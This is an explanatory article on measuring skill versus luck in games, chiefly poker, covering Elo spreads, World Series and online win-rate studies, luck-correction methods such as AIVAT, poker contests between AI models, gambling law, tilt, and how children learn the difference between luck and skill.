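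Luck distorts the spread in the opposite direction, widening it. The median regular had played 49 tournaments, and after that many, luck alone would give equally good players ratings with a standard deviation of about 15 points, a large part of the 22.9 in the table. Both distortions also affect chess when coin flips replace some of its results, so the comparison with 25%-chess is more reliable than any of the match counts. The 1,400 figure mostly reflects how little the data contain about people who played once or twice.

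### What the measure depends on

The spread of ratings in a game depends on who plays it as well as on the game itself. Duersch and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have classed chess as a game of chance if everyone in the chess database had been equally good. The depth of competition that Jerdee and Newman estimate also depends on who enters. It was 1.17 levels for online chess, 1.44 for professional tennis and 1.73 for international football, though few people would conclude that football involves less luck than chess.

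A narrow spread of ratings is hard to interpret, as the dice game Yahtzee shows. The website gave both players identical rolls, so two people who made the same choices would get the same score, yet the spread was narrower than poker's. Players may have differed little in ability, or reasonable choices may still have turned out well or badly depending on later rolls that players couldn't foresee. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

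Elo ratings also depend on who plays whom. If strong players met only strong players and weak ones only weak ones, the best of the weak group would win as often as the best of the strong group and get a similar rating. A few matches between the groups are enough to correct this, though the correction is slow when such matches are rare. The average gap between opponents was 0.66 standard deviations in chess and 1.32 in two-player poker, because good poker players look for bad ones. This helps to explain how professionals can exist in a game that the study classes as mostly chance. They play many tournaments, often several at once, and choose weaker opponents, which gives them a larger edge than the table suggests. One of the three economists paid for his studies this way.

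The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one game. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker*, applied the method to "hyper turbo" tournaments, in which players start with 500 chips instead of 1,500 and have less time for each decision. The compulsory bets are the same, so the chips run out after fewer hands. The standard deviation fell from 22.9 to 5.4, even though the cards and the ranking of hands were the same. A player in the top 1% of regulars would beat one in the bottom 1% in 66.9% of normal-speed tournaments, but in only 54.4% of hyper turbo ones. Lambrecht could not separate the effect of having fewer chips from that of the time pressure.

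Lengthening the contest would have the opposite effect. If the better poker player wins 53.3% of single tournaments, she will win about 57.2% of best-of-seven series. That is more than the 56.4% for 50%-chess, so a best-of-seven series would pass the test that one tournament fails. Tennis probably ranks high partly for the same reason, since a single match contains a hundred points or more. The comparison of poker with 25%-chess is therefore between one short online tournament and one game of chess.

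Stakes and rules made smaller differences. The spread in hyper turbo tournaments was 4.8 with a $60 entry fee and 5.4 with a $3.50 fee, perhaps because only confident and experienced people play for higher stakes. Omaha, in which players get four private cards and must use exactly two, had a wider spread than Texas Hold'em at both speeds.

### Measuring improvement instead

*Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking* (2024) starts from the idea that people get better at games of skill. Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues compared chess with three games popular in India: rummy, the dice game ludo, and teen patti, a betting game with three cards. They split each player's record into two periods and used regression to predict the win rate in the second period from the win rate in the first and the number of games played in each. The coefficient on the first win rate captures lasting differences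 between players, as in a persistence test, and the coefficients on the numbers of games capture learning. The final score gives more weight to learning. Chess scored highest and teen patti lowest, with rummy and ludo in between.

This ranking agrees with the Elo method in putting chess above rummy, but learning and skill differ. Someone can master a simple game in one afternoon, while a grandmaster may play for ten years without improving. This problem appears in the classical chess data, which came from a top tournament where very few players took part in both years. Nothing in the regression significantly predicted their results, so the researchers used an event with more players. The data for the other three games came from online gaming companies, mainly Games24x7, which had a commercial interest in whether their games counted as games of skill.

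A third possibility is to measure some of the luck directly. Ordinary Elo ratings give the same credit for a win with a good hand as for a win with a bad one. *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (Chakraborty, Maitra and Banerjee, 2025) adjusts the formula for rummy to account for the quality of each player's starting hand and the final scores. In 270,000 simulated games between six strategies, the new ratings separated good strategies from bad ones better than ordinary Elo and predicted results more accurately. This could reduce the number of matches needed to identify a good player, if someone has recorded the cards.

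### Whether skill predominates in law

Many countries ban or tightly regulate games of chance but not games of skill. Most popular games mix the two, so courts and legislators have needed a dividing line, and many ask whether chance predominates. Bewersdorff's *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill* derives a simple test for symmetric two-player games. If a coin decides half the games, even a perfect player can win at most 75% of them on average, so skill must predominate in any game where a player's win rate is higher than that. A lower win rate is inconclusive. The length of play also matters. German courts have treated skat as a game of skill when people play at least 36 hands in a tournament, but the matches in the Heidelberg data had between three and twelve.

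In *United States v. DiCristina*, a case about a man who ran a poker club in New York, a federal trial judge ruled in August 2012 that poker was predominantly a game of skill. As Bewersdorff notes, the judge meant over a long enough series of hands, and thought tournament players easily played that many. A federal appeals court reversed the decision a year later without deciding how much skill poker involves. It held that the federal law against illegal gambling businesses does not require chance to predominate. The club fell under the federal law because it broke New York law, under which a game can be gambling if its outcome depends on chance "in a material degree".

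India has recently moved further from the predominance test. For decades its courts protected games of skill such as rummy from bans, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Prohibition of betting and gambling*. A national law passed in 2025 prohibits online games played for money, whether they depend on skill or chance. It took effect on May 1, 2026, as Bar and Bench's *All in* reports. On May 27 the Supreme Court upheld the states' power to ban online games played for stakes, however much skill they require. A separate constitutional challenge to the national law was still pending on July 2, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*. One question before the court is whether treating games of skill and games of chance alike is arbitrary.

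## Poker records from the 2010 World Series and a year of online play

The Elo comparison places poker well below chess, but it counts only who won each match. A poker player who loses most tournaments can still profit from a few large wins. Records of money won and lost show how big a skilled player's edge is and how many hands it takes to appear.

### Skilled players at the World Series

The 2010 World Series of Poker consisted of 57 tournaments in Las Vegas, with entry fees from $1,000 to $50,000. The venue kept an average of 7.5% of the fees and paid out the rest as prizes. About nine entrants in ten won nothing. The lowest prize was roughly twice the entry fee, and prizes rose slowly until the top few places. In one typical tournament, 200th place paid about $2,700, 100th $3,000 and first $571,000. Tournaments are more like startups than cash games are, because they produce many small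 losses and a few very large gains.

*The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (Levitt and Miles, 2011) used complete lists of entrants, which earlier researchers lacked. Levitt and Miles classified 720 of the 32,496 players as skilled, using only information from before the series, such as magazine rankings and previous wins. These 720 players spent $35.6 million on entry fees and won $46.5 million, a return of 30.5%. The other players, as a group, lost 15.6% of their entry fees. Skilled players made an average profit of over $1,200 per tournament, while the others lost an average of over $400.

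Most of that profit came from one tournament, the Main Event, which has a $10,000 entry fee and a first prize of nearly $9 million. It accounted for 6% of the skilled players' entries and about $7.9 million of their $10.9 million profit. Without it, their return was 9.8%, compared with −13.8% for all other players. None of the 720 skilled players can have won the Main Event, because those on one magazine's list took $8.1 million in prizes there and the others took $5.5 million, and neither total is large enough to include the first prize. If a skilled player who won nothing in the Main Event had come first instead, the group's return for the whole series would have been about 55%.

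The results also depend on how one identifies skilled players. Levitt and Miles counted players as skilled if they appeared on at least one of six lists.

| Group | Players | Return, all tournaments | Return without the Main Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUFF magazine's top 250 | 236 | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| PokerPages.com's top 250 | 220 | 29.0% | 14.2% |
| World Poker Tour rankings | 86 | 18.8% | 12.4% |
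| Card Player magazine's top 250 | 209 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Top money winners at the 2009 World Series | 232 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Past winners of a World Series tournament | 311 | −14.3% | −16.3% |
| **On at least one list** | **720** | **30.5%** | **9.8%** |
| On none | 31,776 | −15.6% | −13.8% |

Past winners did about as badly as players who weren't on any list. Winning one tournament takes a lot of luck, and some of those wins may have been many years old.

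Levitt and Miles call the difference in returns highly significant, but a rough check suggests the evidence is weaker. Prize money had a standard deviation of $287,000 among the skilled players, so the average for 720 of them has a standard error of about $10,700, or 22% of what each spent on fees. The gap of 46 percentage points between the two groups is therefore about two standard errors, and the skilled group's profit is less than one and a half standard errors above zero.

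The skilled players' rate of winning prizes is better evidence, because one huge prize can't distort it. They won a prize 12% more often than the average entrant and reached the final table 19% more often. If one entry in ten normally wins a prize, 8,850 entries should produce about 885 prizes. The skilled players won about 990, nearly four standard errors more. At that rate, they still won nothing in almost 89% of their tournaments.

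Levitt and Miles also compared every skilled player with every other player in the same tournament. They could compare a pair only if at least one of the two won a prize, because they didn't know the finishing order of players who won nothing. The skilled player finished higher in 54.9% of these pairs. Baseball teams that had reached the playoffs the year before won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not. Levitt and Miles admit that the comparison is crude. A baseball team also plays 162 games in a regular season, while the skilled poker players entered an average of 12 tournaments.

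Twelve tournaments are far too few to judge an individual player. Poker Academy's *Poker variance in tournaments* gives the example of a player with an expected return of 20% in tournaments with 500 entrants, 75 of whom win prizes. She loses her entry fee 80% of the time, and the standard deviation of one result is 7.2 entry fees. By the square-root law, she needs about 3,500 tournaments to have a 95% chance of being ahead. World Series tournaments had nearly 1,300 entries on average, so results there probably vary even more. Levitt and Miles could detect an edge in one summer only by pooling the results of hundreds of players.

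### Persistence in a year of online poker

Cash games have no giant first prize, and online sites deal many hands. For *Beyond Chance?* (2015), Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder bought records of 76.9 million hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em, played on one site between October 2009 and September 2010. The big blinds were $0.25, $2 and $10. About six people played each hand, for a total of 456 million player-hands. The economists added back the site's commission (the rake) because it differs between sites and isn't part of the game.

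The records cover more than 600,000 accounts, but half played 71 hands or fewer. To test whether players' results persisted, the economists took the 36,570 players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, ranked them by average winnings and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. They then compared the deciles' results over the next six months, when 20,632 of the players were still active.

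The top decile won 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands in the first period and 5.1 in the second. The bottom decile lost 36.1 and then 5.9. Most of the original difference was therefore luck, but a gap of 11 big blinds per 100 hands remained. These averages weight every hand equally. If every player is weighted equally instead, all ten deciles lost money in the second period, because people who lose early often stop before playing enough hands to recover. Players with fewer than 100 hands in that period lost an average of 80 big blinds per 100.

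Ranking players by raw win rate has a serious fault, because a short record or a wild style of play can easily produce an extreme average in either direction. The top decile therefore contained many players who were just as likely to end up in the bottom one. Of the players in the top decile, 13.6% were there again six months later, but 12.3% were in the bottom decile.

The economists' solution was to divide each player's win rate by its standard error. This is the same as

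*BB* / (*s* × √*n*),

where *BB* is the number of big blinds won, *s* the standard deviation of the player's results per hand and *n* the number of hands. They give the example of one player who wins 500 big blinds in 1,000 hands and another who wins 40,000 in 100,000. The first has the higher win rate, at 50 per 100 hands against 40. But if *s* is 8.5 for both, the first scores 1.9 and the second 14.9.

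With this measure, 20.7% of players in the top decile stayed there and only 5.4% fell to the bottom decile. Of the top 1%, 11.4% were in the top 1% again and 32.8% in the top 10%. Chance alone would give 1% and 10%. Some of this persistence may come from playing habits rather than ability, because winning players score higher the more they play, and people who play a lot in one half of the year probably do so in the next.

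### The low share of variance explained

Even so, past results predicted little about any one player. The win rate in the first period explained 2.2% of the variance in win rates in the second. Adding the number of hands, the player's tournament rating and two measures of style raised this to 3.3%. With the noise-adjusted measure, the figures were 4.9% and 8.1%. Tight players, who played fewer of the hands they were dealt, did better on average, as did aggressive players, who bet and raised more often than they called.

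These percentages can understate the role of skill because they are squared correlations. In the persistence test, the correlation itself estimates the share of variance due to skill. The economists also compared each player's first 1,000 hands with the next 1,000, which removes the effect of losers stopping early. The first set explained 0.5% of the variance in the second, so the correlation was about 0.07 and skill accounted for roughly 7% of the variance in win rate. With 10,000 hands in each set, the explained variance was 2.5% and skill's share was about 16%.

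If the players in the second comparison had differed as much in skill, ten times as many hands should have raised the share further, to about 43%. But that comparison included only people who had played at least 20,000 hands. They were probably more alike in skill, since many of the worst players would have run out of money or patience by then. After a statistical correction for noise in both sets of hands, differences in skill appeared almost constant over time.

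Pooling players has a much larger effect. The economists combined each percentile of players into a single imaginary player, with about two million hands in the first period and one million in the second. First-period results then explained 67% of the variance in second-period win rates and 80% of the variance in the noise-adjusted measure. These percentages describe large groups, and no single member of the top percentile was nearly so predictable.

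### What the threshold of 1,500 hands means

The study's best-known result, that skill outweighs chance in poker after about 1,500 hands, comes from a simulation. The economists took the top 1% and bottom 1% of players in the first six months, by the noise-adjusted measure, and pooled each group's hands from the second six months. They drew a random sample of hands from each pool, checked which had won more, and repeated this 25,000 times for each sample size. The top group's sample had won more in 75% of the comparisons once each sample contained 1,471 hands.

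They chose 75% because, as in Bewersdorff's legal test, the better player would win that often if skill decided half the contests and a coin toss decided the rest.

The threshold depends heavily on which players are compared. It was 6,512 hands when the groups were the top and bottom 10% instead of 1%. When the groups were based on raw win rates, it was 2,139 hands for the top and bottom 1% and 7,293 for the 10% groups. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers wrote that "skilled players" outdo "relatively unskilled" ones three quarters of the time after 1,471 hands, without mentioning how extreme the two groups were.

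The simulation compares only which of two players has done better. Both could be losing, so the figure does not mean that a good player will probably have made money by then. The players were also facing whoever was at their tables rather than each other, so the economists argue that skill would show sooner in a direct contest.

At 60 to 80 hands an hour, 1,500 hands take 19 to 25 hours at one table. An expert witness in the DiCristina case had put the threshold at a few hundred hands. He predicted players' skill from their style, but he measured style and winnings over the same hands. Potter van Loon and his co-authors point out that good cards make people bet more aggressively and win more, so some of what he called skill was luck.

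### An experiment with 60 controlled hands

A German experiment seems to contradict this. Its 300 participants played 60 hands each on computers, at tables of three experts and three average players. The cards were fixed in advance and identical at every table. One expert and one average player received better cards than normal, another pair average cards and the third pair worse ones. The experts did not finish with significantly more money than the average players, as Ritter Meduna von Riedburg (2018) reports in *Die subjektive Wahrnehmung des Pokerspiels*, a doctoral thesis on how the players saw the game. The quality of the cards had the largest effect, though experts with bad cards lost less than average players with bad cards. The researchers concluded that poker should count as a game of chance, at least under certain conditions.

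One possible explanation is that the experts weren't very skilled. Discover magazine wondered whether they had played fewer than 1,000 hands. But 60 hands would be too few to reliably show even a real expert's skill. In the online simulation, the top 1% of players were behind the bottom 1% in 47% of samples of 10 hands and 43% of samples of 100.

The size of the experiment didn't fully make up for this. Half the participants played the no-limit game, 75 of them experts and 75 average players. The top and bottom 1% online differed by 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 13 in 60 hands. With the usual amount of luck, the difference between the averages of two groups of 75 has a standard error of about 11. So a gap of 13 big blinds would have been statistically significant only about one time in five. Fixing the cards would have improved these odds by reducing the noise, but we don't know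 by how much.

The experiment also made the cards matter more than they do in normal play, because some people received good ones throughout. Over thousands of hands, everyone gets about the same share of good and bad cards. The cards can therefore decide a session of 60 hands even if skill determines the results over a year.

### How many hands a winning player needs

The online simulation can also be used to calculate how long a good player must wait for a reliable profit. With a gap of 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands, the top group was behind 29% of the time after 1,000 hands and 4% of the time after 10,000. If results are normally distributed, both figures imply a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds per 100 hands for each player. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

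After *h* hundreds of hands, such a player expects to have won 5*h* big blinds, with a standard deviation of 85√*h*. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected winnings must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

√*h* = 1.645 × 85 / 5 ≈ 28, and *h* ≈ 782.

She therefore needs about 78,000 hands.

| Hands | Expected winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
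| 60 | 3 | 66 | 52% |
| 1,500 | 75 | 329 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 850 | 72% |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 1,901 | 91% |
| 78,000 | 3,900 | 2,374 | 95% |

Playing 78,000 hands at one online table would take about 1,000 to 1,300 hours. Someone who plays four tables at once could finish in two or three months of full-time work, if dividing her attention didn't reduce her edge. If she wins only 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, she needs four times as many hands, or about 313,000. Rake can take away much of a small edge, which increases the number of hands needed. In the online data, 37.5% of players would have made a profit without rake, but only 32% did after paying it.

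The calculation assumes a constant win rate. Card Player's *Variance* objects that a good player may win a lot at a table with three weak opponents, win a little with one, and lose the rake with none. It also objects to the use of a normal curve, although the totals in the online simulation came close to one as the number of hands grew. The changing win rate is the more serious problem, because a player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands this year may not do so next year if the weak players leave.

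### Smaller differences at higher stakes

Players who move up to higher stakes usually face better opponents, and the differences in skill there may be smaller. In the hyper turbo tournaments that Lambrecht studied, ratings were slightly closer together at higher stakes. With a $3.50 entry fee, a player in the top 1% had to play 59 matches against a player in the bottom 1% to have at least a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. With a $60 fee, the player had to play 67.

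The online cash games partly support the idea that the gap between players narrows as stakes rise. When Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked players by the noise-adjusted measure, the top and bottom deciles later differed by 8.0 big blinds per 100 hands in the $0.25 game, 10.8 in the $2 game and 6.8 in the $10 game. The gap was smallest at the highest stakes but didn't shrink steadily. The researchers also cite a 2010 study by Siler, who found that online players differed less in style and results as stakes rose.

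If mainly confident and experienced players move up to higher stakes, luck accounts for more of the difference between winners and losers there, even though the players are better.

### Subtracting luck from a result

An analyst can sometimes measure luck and remove it from a player's results instead of waiting for it to average out. Suppose two players each stake $100 with cards still to come, and the one with an 80% chance of winning loses. On average she would receive 80% of the $200 pot, or $160, which is $60 more than she staked. Her $100 loss therefore combines a $60 gain from her play with a $160 loss from bad luck.

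If she had won, her profit would have been $100, with $60 from the play and $40 from luck. Luck adds $40 four times in five and subtracts $160 once in five, which averages zero. Recording $60 whether she wins or loses doesn't change her average result, but it removes the $80 standard deviation from each such hand.

This correction covers only the cards dealt after the last bet. A player with two aces has about an 80% chance of beating one with two kings, and in most games both would bet everything. Much of the $60 would then come from the luck of being dealt the aces rather than good play.

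A fuller method corrects for every card. It starts with an estimate of how much each position is worth to a player. After each card, the average value over all the cards that might have come is subtracted from the position's new value, and the difference is then subtracted from the player's result. In the example, the average value before the cards was +$60 and the value afterwards was −$100, a difference of −$160. Subtracting this from the $100 loss gives a corrected result of +$60.

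The corrections average zero even if the estimated values are wrong, because each compares the value of one card with the average value of all the possible cards. Bad estimates remove less noise, but they don't favour either side. This holds only if the values don't depend on the result they correct. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) warn in *AV-AIVAT* that adjusting the values after seeing the results can make a difference appear significant when it isn't.

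### Poker programs and contests between AI models

Researchers developed these corrections because testing poker programs against people was slow and expensive. The program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about three times a strong professional's usual win rate.

A method called AIVAT cut the number of hands needed by a factor of more than ten, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). It corrects for the luck of the cards and for a program's own random choices, such as bluffing one time in three, because the probabilities of those choices are known. It can't correct for a human opponent's choices in this way, because their probabilities aren't known. Researchers used AIVAT when they tested two other programs, DeepStack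 and Pluribus, against professionals.

More recent contests have been between general-purpose AI models. In the 2025 PokerBattle contest, nine models each started with $100,000 and played cash games with $10 and $20 blinds. OpenAI's o3 won, but after 3,799 hands it was only $3,050, or about 150 big blinds, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to FeedBagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. If results varied as much as in the human cash games, the difference between two equally good players would have a standard deviation of about 740 big blinds. The contest therefore could not show which of the two was better, though TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credited o3's victory to consistent play.

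GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, had AI models play 5,000 hands each against its own program and adjusted the results with AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands, which would normally suggest it was much the better player. After the adjustment, that became a loss of 17.8. Luck therefore accounted for nearly 47 big blinds per 100 hands, or more than 2,300 in total. Claude Opus 4.6 also went from a win of 20.9 to a loss of 20.4. GPT-5.3 lost 26.3 before the adjustment and 16.0 after it, the smallest adjusted loss of any model.

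Estimates of AIVAT's benefit vary. Provost and colleagues say it gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands. *PokerSkill* (2026) estimates that it cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of about 30, so 5,000 adjusted hands are as informative as 150,000 unadjusted ones. At the prices it reports for running AI models, 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each version tested. In the 71,439 hands that Li and colleagues studied, AIVAT typically reduced the variance by a factor of 54.

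Another way to reduce luck is to deal the same cards twice. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a two-player poker tournament for AI models, and Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the full test in *Game Arena*. Every possible pair of the ten models played 10,000 deals, then replayed them with the cards swapped, so both models held the same hands. This removes only part of the luck, because the models may bet differently the second time and end up in different situations.

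Every model played about 180,000 hands. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won with 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, clearly ahead of o3 at 29.7. Even with so many hands, the uncertainty ranges for Claude Opus 4.5 (17.6) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.8) overlapped. xAI's Grok 4 came third with 27.1, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from large wins over weak players, above all GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

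All these tests fixed the number of hands in advance. Stopping once the result was clear would take fewer hands, but anyone who keeps checking and stops at the first favourable moment can easily mistake a lucky run for skill. Li and colleagues simulated entries that had no real advantage. An evaluator who watched an ordinary confidence interval and stopped as soon as it looked favourable wrongly found an advantage in 61% of cases. They recommend wider intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at them. Estimating a win rate to within one big blind per hand with such intervals typically took 74 times as many hands with unadjusted results as with results corrected for luck.

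## How poker players explain winning and losing

Most poker players judge their play mainly by what they win and lose, without correcting for luck, and this can badly mislead them. In the earlier example, a player has four hearts, with one card to come and $100 in the pot. Calling $20 gains her about $3.50 on average, although she loses four times in five. Calling $40 with the same cards would cost her about $12.60 on average, yet she would win exactly as often, so she can't tell the good call from the bad one by whether it won.

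A player can learn more about her skill from a game of chess than from a poker tournament. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be one standard deviation better or one standard deviation worse than her opponent. Using the winning chances that Duersch and colleagues estimated, and ignoring draws, after one win at chess she is 2.7 times as likely to be the better player as the worse one. After one win in a short online poker tournament, she is only 1.14 times as likely. She would need seven or eight more wins than losses at poker to learn as much as she does from a single game of chess. Anyone who understands the roulette wheel already knows that roulette involves no skill.

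Even a long record of winning or losing at poker can reflect luck as well as skill. *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2020) simulated 900 equally good players, each with an expected win of 3 big blinds per 100 hands and a big blind of €1. After 200,000 hands, the average player should be €6,000 ahead, but the luckiest had won more than €15,000 and the unluckiest had lost about €5,000. By the square-root law, about one such player in twenty would still be behind after that many hands, which would take about 2,500 hours or more at one table.

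### Forecasts compared with results

For *Overconfidence in Tournaments* (2010), Park and Santos-Pinto asked players at two poker tournaments in California and a chess tournament in Portugal to predict what percentage of the field they would beat. They paid up to $20 for an accurate forecast and nothing for one off by more than about five percentage points. The last column of the table shows how much of the variance in finishing places the forecasts explained, on a scale adjusted because nobody can beat less than 0% or more than 100% of the field.

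| Tournament | Forecasts | Average overestimate | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, March 2004 | 122 | 10.0 points | 0.1% |
| Poker, May 2004 | 116 | 7.1 points | 0.7% |
| Chess, July 2005 | 60 | 7.0 points | 39% |

At the second poker tournament, players could also take a sure $2 or bet on their own finishing place. About a third chose the riskiest bet, which paid $20 for finishing in the top tenth, and 6 of those 48 players won. Players earned an average of $2.01, compared with about $2.00 for random choices. Chess players offered similar bets earned an average of €1.65, compared with €1.00 for random choices.

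The poker players may have had some idea how good they were, even though Park and Santos-Pinto call their forecasts random guesses. If finishing places were as noisy as the results of the online tournaments that Duersch and colleagues studied, even forecasts from players who knew their exact ability could have explained only about 1% of the variance in finishing places. The average overestimate is better evidence of a mistake, because luck should push as many players above their forecasts as below them. The overestimate was similar in poker and chess, and one reason for it may be that people who overrate themselves are more likely to enter tournaments.

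Chess players had much better information, since the organisers posted everyone's Elo rating at the door. They estimated fairly accurately how many entrants had lower ratings (a correlation of 0.87 with the true number), but didn't fully use this knowledge in their forecasts. One possible explanation, from *Unskilled and optimistic*, is that people know where they stand but still expect to do better this time. After allowing for tournament experience, forecasts were about 3 percentage points closer to the result for each additional 100 Elo points a player had.

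Testing skill directly also avoids the noise in poker results. MacKay, Bard and colleagues (2014), in *Do pokers players know how good they are?*, had 278 gamblers play Texas Hold'em against a computer program that could also estimate their skill. Those who gambled online rated their own poker skill more highly than those who gambled offline, but they played no better against the program. Among the online gamblers, self-rated skill varied with how often they also gambled offline and how long they played.

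Playing may also teach less about probability than players think. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, poker experts estimated probabilities much more accurately than novices and amateurs, but amateurs were not significantly more accurate than novices.

### Taking credit and blaming luck

Poker players may overrate themselves because they attribute their wins to skill and their losses to luck, a habit psychologists call self-serving attribution. Suppose a player raises her opinion of herself by one point after each win but lowers it by only half a point after each loss, because she partly blames the cards. After 50 wins and 50 losses, her opinion of herself will have risen by 25 points, even though her record is even.

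In an experiment with a computer game, how people explained a result affected how much they learned from it, which supports one part of this account. *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level* reports that people raised their estimates of their own skill more after wins they credited to themselves than after wins they credited to outside causes. They also lowered their estimates more after losses they blamed on themselves. The effects were moderate, at 0.52 standard deviations for wins and 0.43 for losses, and larger when people judged someone else's skill, at 1.01 and 0.62.

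It is less certain that poker players explain their results in a self-serving way. *Perspective of Internet Poker Players on Harm-Reduction Strategies* raises this only as a possibility. *Perceived Impact of Gambling Advertising can Predict Gambling Severity* cites three studies to support the view that poker players rely too much on their skill compared with other gamblers. It also cites one that found no difference in how the two groups think, but the example it gives is cognitive flexibility, which is different from taking credit for wins. Relying on skill isn't necessarily a mistake in poker. A convincing test would ask the same players to explain both their wins and their losses, then compare their answers with the luck calculated from the cards. Without such a test, there is stronger evidence that poker players overestimate their results than that self-serving attribution is the cause.

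### Anger after bad luck

Poker players say they are "on tilt" when anger or frustration makes them play badly. Jussi Palomäki, a Finnish cognitive scientist who has played more than two million hands, began studying tilt after it made him lose more than a thousand euros in some sessions. He and his colleagues collected written accounts of heavy losses from 60 online players, 54 of which were usable, for *New Perspectives on Emotional Processes and Decision Making* (Palomäki, 2013). Many players described disbelief, then a sense of injustice, then an attempt to win the money back. Afterwards they slept badly and felt disappointed in themselves.

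Palomäki explains the sense of injustice with the example of a player who bets everything on two aces, the best starting hand, and one opponent calls. On average she wins about 80% of the pot, but no single hand pays 80%, and she comes to feel she ought to win all of it. She then feels robbed if she loses, and if she wins she thinks she got what she deserved and doesn't notice that she was also lucky.

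Less experienced players in these accounts often blamed bad luck for their anger. One complained that terrible opponents hit cards more often than the odds should allow. Experienced players were more likely to be angry about their own mistakes, and many described bad luck as mere variance that didn't matter if they had played correctly. One, who had played five million hands, expected variance to balance out eventually and leave his results at the level he deserved.

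That belief is calming, but it resembles the gambler's fallacy, because later cards don't make up for earlier ones. Blaming variance can also be an excuse. Palomäki notes that most players, including many experienced ones, lose money over time, and a losing player who blames every loss on variance will not look for mistakes.

The group then ran two larger online surveys. Among 354 players, those with more experience dwelt less on their losses and were less likely to believe they could influence luck. They also made better decisions in two hypothetical hands. Each extra point on the experience scale raised the odds of a correct answer by 20% in one hand and 13% in the other.

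The second survey, of 417 players, was about tilt itself. Palomäki and colleagues report that 88% had tilted at least once in their last six months of active play, and 24% more than ten times. Players who were more upset by losing reported worse tilt. Adding this sensitivity to a statistical model raised the share of variance the model explained from 18% to 28%. Some of that link comes from how the questions were worded, since one scale covered anger after losing and the other defined tilt as a strong negative emotion.

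Experienced players reported more severe tilt than inexperienced ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction, possibly because they play more and the severity scale counted episodes. Someone who plays ten times as many hands and tilts a third as often per hand will still have more than three times as many episodes. Palomäki also suggests that experienced players may notice a loss of control that beginners would overlook.

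All of these players chose to answer a questionnaire about poker, and people with strong feelings about tilt may have been more eager to take part, so the 88% figure can't be applied to poker players in general. The surveys found links between experience, dwelling on losses and sensitivity to losing, and an unpublished survey of international players found the same links. But these links don't establish that experience teaches people to accept variance, because players who hate losing may give up early, leaving calmer people among the experienced. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same players from their first hands.

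Records of play and experiments avoid some of these problems. Palomäki and colleagues cite two studies of online hands in which players took more risks when losing and fewer when winning. *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* found that skilled players in two-player online tournaments were more likely than others to stop while ahead, but played worse while chasing losses. Palomäki and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people made less accurate poker decisions after reading stories that made them angry. The effect depended on the screen showing a pair of human eyes that followed the cursor, so anger alone may not be enough.

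### How children learn the difference

Children have to learn that luck and skill are different. In *Differentiation of the Concepts of Luck and Skill*, Nicholls and Miller (1985) showed children from kindergarten to eighth grade (about 5 to 14 years old) two versions of a picture-matching task. The pictures were visible in the skill version and face down in the luck version, where players could only guess. The researchers then asked about other children's results.

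They found four levels of understanding. Children at the lowest level went by how complicated each task looked. They thought the luck task needed less effort because there was less to look at, but still expected trying harder to help. Only children at the highest level clearly understood that effort could not affect a guess. When they failed, these children spent less time than the others on the luck task and more on the skill task.

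*Illusory Contingency in Children at the State Fair* (Weisz, 1981) found a similar change with age outside the laboratory. Weisz's team interviewed 51 children who had just played games of pure chance at a fair in North Carolina, such as pulling plastic ducks with hidden prize labels from a pond. Among the children who explained their result clearly, 8 of the 11 aged 6 to 10 mentioned something about themselves, such as practice, while 14 of the 17 aged 11 to 14 gave an answer such as luck.

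The children also predicted how many prizes other children would win in five tries. The younger group expected 3.3 prizes for a child who tried hard and 1.1 for one who hardly tried. The older group expected 2.2 and 1.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Still, 17 of the 21 older children predicted different results for the two, although most had just called their own result luck. An earlier experiment by Weisz, with cards drawn blind from a shuffled deck, had also found that older children were less prone to this mistake but still made it.

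Children who had won the prize they wanted expected effort to win them an extra 2.5 prizes in five tries, compared with 0.8 among those who had not. This is direct evidence of self-serving beliefs about a game of chance, though only 17 of the children had won.

Children seem to change what they mean by "luck" over the same years. In *When Something Like a Ladybug Lands on You*, researchers interviewed 103 children aged 4 to 10. Belief in luck was strongest at about age 6, and by 10 there was considerable doubt. The youngest children used the word for anything good that happened, while many older ones used it to mean chance.

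The exact ages may depend on how researchers ask. Learning and the Brain's *How Do Children Explain Academic Success?* describes work by Muradoglu and Cimpian, who found that even 5-year-olds could distinguish effort from ability on a new version of an older test. The test did not involve luck, but it suggests that a confusing task can make young children seem to understand less than they do.

### Describing a task as skill or chance

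Adults know the difference between skill and chance, so an experimenter can describe the same task to them as either one. The American psychologist Julian Rotter predicted that people would revise their expectations more when they thought they controlled the results. A success would then be evidence of how they will do on the next attempt, which it would not be at roulette.

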